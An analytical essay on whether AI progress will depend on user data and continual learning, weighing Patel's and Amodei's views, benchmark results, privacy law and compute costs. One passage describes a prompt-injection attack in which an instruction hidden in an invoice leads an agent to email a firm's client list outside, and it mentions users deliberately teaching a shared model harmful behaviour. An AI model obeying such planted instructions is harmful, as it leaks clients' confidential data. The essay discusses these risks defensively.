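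Several new companies are built on this argument. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes software that learns how an organisation works and rewrites employees' prompts before they reach a general model. The article cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, in which 80% said AI had made them more productive but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings, about the same as a year earlier. General models improved a great deal in that year, so something other than model quality seems to be holding earnings back. The cause could be that models lack knowledge of how each organisation works, but it could also be slow procurement, or employees using the time they save for work that brings in no money.

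Jessy Lin, co-founder of the start-up Engram, says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that the bottleneck is understanding new and changing contexts, more than raw intelligence. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed make a broader argument they call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises it as the idea that the world is so much more complex than any model that a model has to keep updating. Sutton and Javed's new company wants to build agents that learn from their own experience, which need not be specific to any one user.

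### Patel's case for learning on the job

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that further gains depend on user data (Patel, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models for production work on his show, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing what he and the audience liked, but a model lost whatever it had picked up when the session ended.

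Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the next student reads notes about the mistake before playing for the first time. In his view, no set of notes would make a beginner play well. He concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected more data on each job. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

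The analogy works for skills that people can't put into words, but it assumes every student is a beginner. A model that has already learned to edit is more like a professional saxophonist, who would benefit a good deal from notes about one bandleader's taste.

In the comments under Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast problem, although nobody sold it as an easy product. He argued that problems other than learning on the job, such as getting confused during long tasks, hold models back in most useful work. He also thought that human and machine learning differ in degree. He said people learn more from each example and better judge whether they did well, but models were improving at both. If he is right, general research could close much of the gap.

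In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel (2025) later used the argument against the developers' own plans. Developers were paying for training environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel, which would be a waste if they were about to produce a model that could learn these skills on the job. Patel expected a first version of continual learning in 2026 but thought that matching people's ability to learn on the job might take another five to ten years.

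### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him in August 2025 as saying there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". In Patel's February 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he argued that AI may not need continual learning.

Amodei argued that pretraining and reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks give a model such broad skills that it may need little practice in any one job. He said it can pick up the rest from its context window, since a million tokens is as much as a person could read in days or weeks. He thought these two kinds of learning might be enough for the extremely capable AI he expects, and would in any case be enough to earn trillions of dollars. He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance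 of solving it within a year or two.

Amodei's main example was programming. He told Patel that users of Claude Code rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the code. Patel objected that programming is unusual, since a codebase already stores most of what a newcomer needs to know. *Continual Learning Bench* is consistent with both views. Its best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a full record of its earlier work, gained almost nothing from that record on a series of tasks in one codebase. It may have found everything it needed in the code each time, as Amodei would expect, or it may have failed to learn.

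Amodei calls longer context an engineering problem. By the earlier estimate, an office worker writes about 300,000 tokens in six months, which fits in today's largest windows. Patel suggested 10 million or 100 million tokens, to cover everything an employee reads, hears and tries in that time. With Tencent's Hy3, the cache for 10 million tokens would take up 3.3 TB, more than five times the size of the model's weights. Developers can compress the cache, but for now storing long experience this way takes a lot of memory, and much of that experience is never recorded as text.

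Patel and Amodei disagree less about user data than they seem to. When Patel asked how a model would replace his video editor, Amodei said it would study the history of edits, read what viewers wrote and question Patel and his staff, all of which is data about one user. They disagree about whether the model can use that data in its context window or has to change its weights to learn from it.

### A test of learning from notes

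*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests the arrangement that Patel criticises. The weights stay frozen, but the agent can keep notes and skills. Each of the exam's 120 tasks consists of five related assignments from one job, and the agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Later assignments draw on what the agent could learn in earlier ones, such as a user's preferences or the conventions of a profession.

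In the more generous of two settings, an agent that fails an assignment learns which category of requirement it missed and can try once more. Even with this help, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. The scoring is strict because an agent must meet every requirement in an assignment, about 27 on average, and failing the second attempt forfeits the task's remaining assignments. If the chance of passing were the same for each assignment, a score of 47.7% would correspond to passing about 76% of the assignments attempted. The score also does not separate skill at the job from learning from experience.

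In the other setting, agents get one attempt and no feedback. Adding the feedback and the second attempt raised completion by a median of only 5.3 points across the systems tested, and part of that gain may have come from trying again. On this evidence, agents make limited use of correction, which supports Patel's complaint. But a developer who trained a model to use feedback better could sell that improvement to everyone.

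Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. In August 2026, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* described it as still to come. Patel now argued that once it arrived, the best model would attract the most users, learn the most from their work and pull further ahead. He also expected developers to learn how to merge what separate copies had learned. Users' data would then drive progress, but much of the gain would go into a shared model.

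### Gains that needed nobody's files

The example of BloombergGPT, an earlier specialised model, is a reason not to assume that further gains will depend on user data. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained this 50-billion-parameter model on a roughly even mix of general text and financial text, much of the latter from its own archives. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on most of the financial tasks compared. On questions about company reports that require calculation, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly, against 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was still better at identifying the names of companies and people.

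GPT-4 was much larger, so this isn't a clean test of specialised data, but it does show that a general model can make up for a lack of field-specific training. General models have overtaken models with more knowledge of a field, but their training can't supply facts about a user's current situation, such as what one of Bloomberg's clients holds in its portfolio that morning.

More recent comparisons are less one-sided. A small model beat GPT-5 on PersonaMem-v2, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 cost far less per task than Claude Opus 4.7, so specialisation can still be worthwhile on narrow tasks or when cost matters. But neither model is specific to one user.

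Some of the largest recent gains came on tests where a user's files would not help, such as FrontierMath, whose problems are self-contained. When Epoch AI launched its hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solves 98%, although Epoch AI corrected the problem set between the two results.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games and measures how well it learns to play them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra that September. With software from OpenAI that manages the model's context, Astra scored 99.9%. These results are good evidence for Amodei's view that a model with frozen weights can learn something new while it works. But a game gives feedback after every move, whereas an accountant may not discover a wrong entry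 until the audit.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further than Amodei. According to Transformer, he told his readers that developers only need to keep scaling to get something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that models stuck at roughly their current level without continual learning would still transform the economy. That could be true even if further progress depended on user data. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, is less sure that scaling will be enough. A system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and absorb the answer without losing older knowledge. No system had shown this ability when he spoke to Transformer in early 2026.

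### Substitutes and complements

Whether better general models make user data less valuable or more valuable depends on how the two combine. Sometimes either one is enough. The model works out the right answer by itself with probability s, or the user's data supplies it with probability k. If these are independent,

success = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − k)

The data adds k(1 − s), which shrinks as the model improves, so the data and the model's ability are what economists call substitutes. For example, when a model chooses the usual tax treatment for a repair, last year's entry helps only if the model doesn't know the rule.

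Other tasks need both. To reconcile a year of accounts, a model needs the skill to do it (probability s) and the right facts about the client (probability k), so

success = s × k

Here better data helps a skilled model more than an unskilled one, so skill and data are complements. The table uses invented numbers. In the first row, s rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the data has a 0.2 chance of supplying the answer. In the second and third rows, s rises from 0.2 to 1. The data raises k from 0.5 to 0.6 in the second and from 0 to 0.6 in the third.

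| How they combine | Weak model, no user data | Weak model, user data | Strong model, no user data | Strong model, user data | Points from user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 50% | 60% | 90% | 92% | 10, then 2 |
| Complements | 10% | 12% | 50% | 60% | 2, then 10 |
| User data is essential | 0% | 12% | 0% | 60% | 12, then 60 |

In the second row, user data becomes five times as valuable, but progress doesn't depend on it. A firm gains 48 points from the better model if it supplies its data and 40 if it doesn't. The third row is the only one in which all progress stops without the data.

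Even there, the third claim doesn't follow. If the accounting firm gave both models the same ledger, its success rate rose from 12% to 60% because the model improved. User data would be a source of further gains if firms recorded more of what they know, or gave models access to files they had previously withheld. After that, progress would again depend on better models and better ways of using the data.

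The gain in points alone doesn't show which case applies. In the first row, user data corrects a fifth of each model's errors, and the gain in points falls only because the strong model makes fewer errors. *Continual Learning Bench* avoids this problem by dividing the gain from earlier experience by the largest gain still possible. Its tasks involve things only the owner would know, such as the conventions of a database. The table gives its results for models that kept a full record of their work. The last column is a rough calculation from the published averages, on a scale where GPT-5.4 without experience scores 0 and a perfect system scores 100.

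| Model | Share of possible gain achieved | Approximate score without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | −4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | −12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | −10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −13 |

Opus gained less from experience than Sonnet, and Pro gained less than Flash, although Anthropic and Google sell Opus and Pro as the stronger models. This suggests that experience and general ability are substitutes. But Opus and Pro also did worse on these tasks without experience. If the models are ranked by that score instead, the two best gained the most, which suggests that experience and ability are complements. Five models are too few to settle the question, especially with such wide margins of error, and all of them date from the same few months.

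### Who may use the data

User data can drive progress only if models are allowed to access it. Amodei told Patel that large companies adopt even an easy tool like Claude Code months later than start-ups, because it has to pass legal, security and compliance checks and somebody has to change the permissions. Patel was sceptical. He said that companies still go to the trouble of hiring people, although a new model can read a company's whole message archive in minutes. His comparison leaves out that a company can hold an employee responsible for a leak.

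Access permissions affect the choice between retrieval and training. When software retrieves documents for a request, it can check which ones the person asking is entitled to read. A model trained on the payroll has no such check and might reveal a salary to anyone who asks in the right way. The accounting firm would therefore need a separate adapter for each group of staff with its own access rights. If it had to keep ten clients' records separate, each adapter would learn from only a fraction of the firm's records.

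Much of a firm's data also concerns people who never agreed to its use in AI. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and it may not reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Using a model to prepare a client's accounts may well fall within the original purpose, but training a model that other clients will use is much harder to justify. An AI company that processes the data on the firm's behalf may act only on the firm's instructions, so it can't decide by itself to train on the data.

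Developers' policies treat business customers' data differently from consumers' data. In 2023 OpenAI made it the default not to train on data that business customers send through its API. Anthropic began asking consumers in August 2025 whether it could train on their chats, but excluded commercial customers from the change. The most valuable records of work are therefore mostly unavailable for training unless the customer agrees.

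Patel expects developers to resist this. If models come to learn mainly from use, developers might offer discounts to companies that allow training on their sessions, or withhold the best models from those that refuse. A company that agreed would find it hard to leave, since switching to another model would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience. Leaving would be easier if the company kept its knowledge in files, which it could give to any model.

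An agent becomes harder to secure as it gains access to more data. An attacker can hide an instruction in an invoice, such as a request to email the client list to an outside address. An agent that can read the invoice, open the client list and send email might obey it. A firm can reduce the risk by removing one of these abilities, but then the agent can do less of the job. Patel notes that when a shared model learns from many users, one of them could also deliberately teach it harmful behaviour.

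Often a third company controls the data. An accounting firm's messages may be in Slack and its ledgers in another supplier's software. In May 2025 Salesforce, which owns Slack, changed its terms to stop outside developers from exporting messages in bulk or using them to train language models. A software supplier with its own AI product has a reason to deny competitors access to its customers' data, even when the customers would like to share it.

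If learning requires changing all of a model's weights, it will cost large organisations less per user than small ones. A chip has to read the weights from memory at each step of generating text, which takes about as long for one user as for many. By Patel's estimate, a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it serves more than 2,400 sequences at once, and a person with a private copy might need over 100 times as much compute for the same work. An accounting firm whose 100 employees each ran five agents would have 500 sequences, about a fifth of the number needed to run efficiently. Low-rank adapters avoid most of this extra compute, if they can hold what the model has to learn.

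### Where dependence is plausible

A task depends on user data if an outsider with access to the user's records and colleagues would do it much better than an equally skilled outsider without that access.

Bookkeeping for a particular client, maintaining a company's private software, scheduling around colleagues' habits and editing a show to its host's taste all pass this test. For the first two, most of the knowledge the model lacks is already in files, so better search and longer context could supply it. Editing to a host's taste is more likely to justify changing the model's weights, because the host may be unable to explain why one cut is better than another.

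Proving a theorem, translating a published article, writing a self-contained program and explaining the tax code all fail the test, because everything the model needs is in the request or in public knowledge. Improvements on these tasks therefore depend on the general model.

Much valuable work falls between these groups. A doctor needs the patient's records, but a better understanding of disease would improve the diagnosis even if the records stayed the same. An AI researcher has to know which experiments the team has already tried, but also needs the judgement to choose the next one. User data may be indispensable to such work every day, while most of the improvement over the years comes from models that reason better about the same data.
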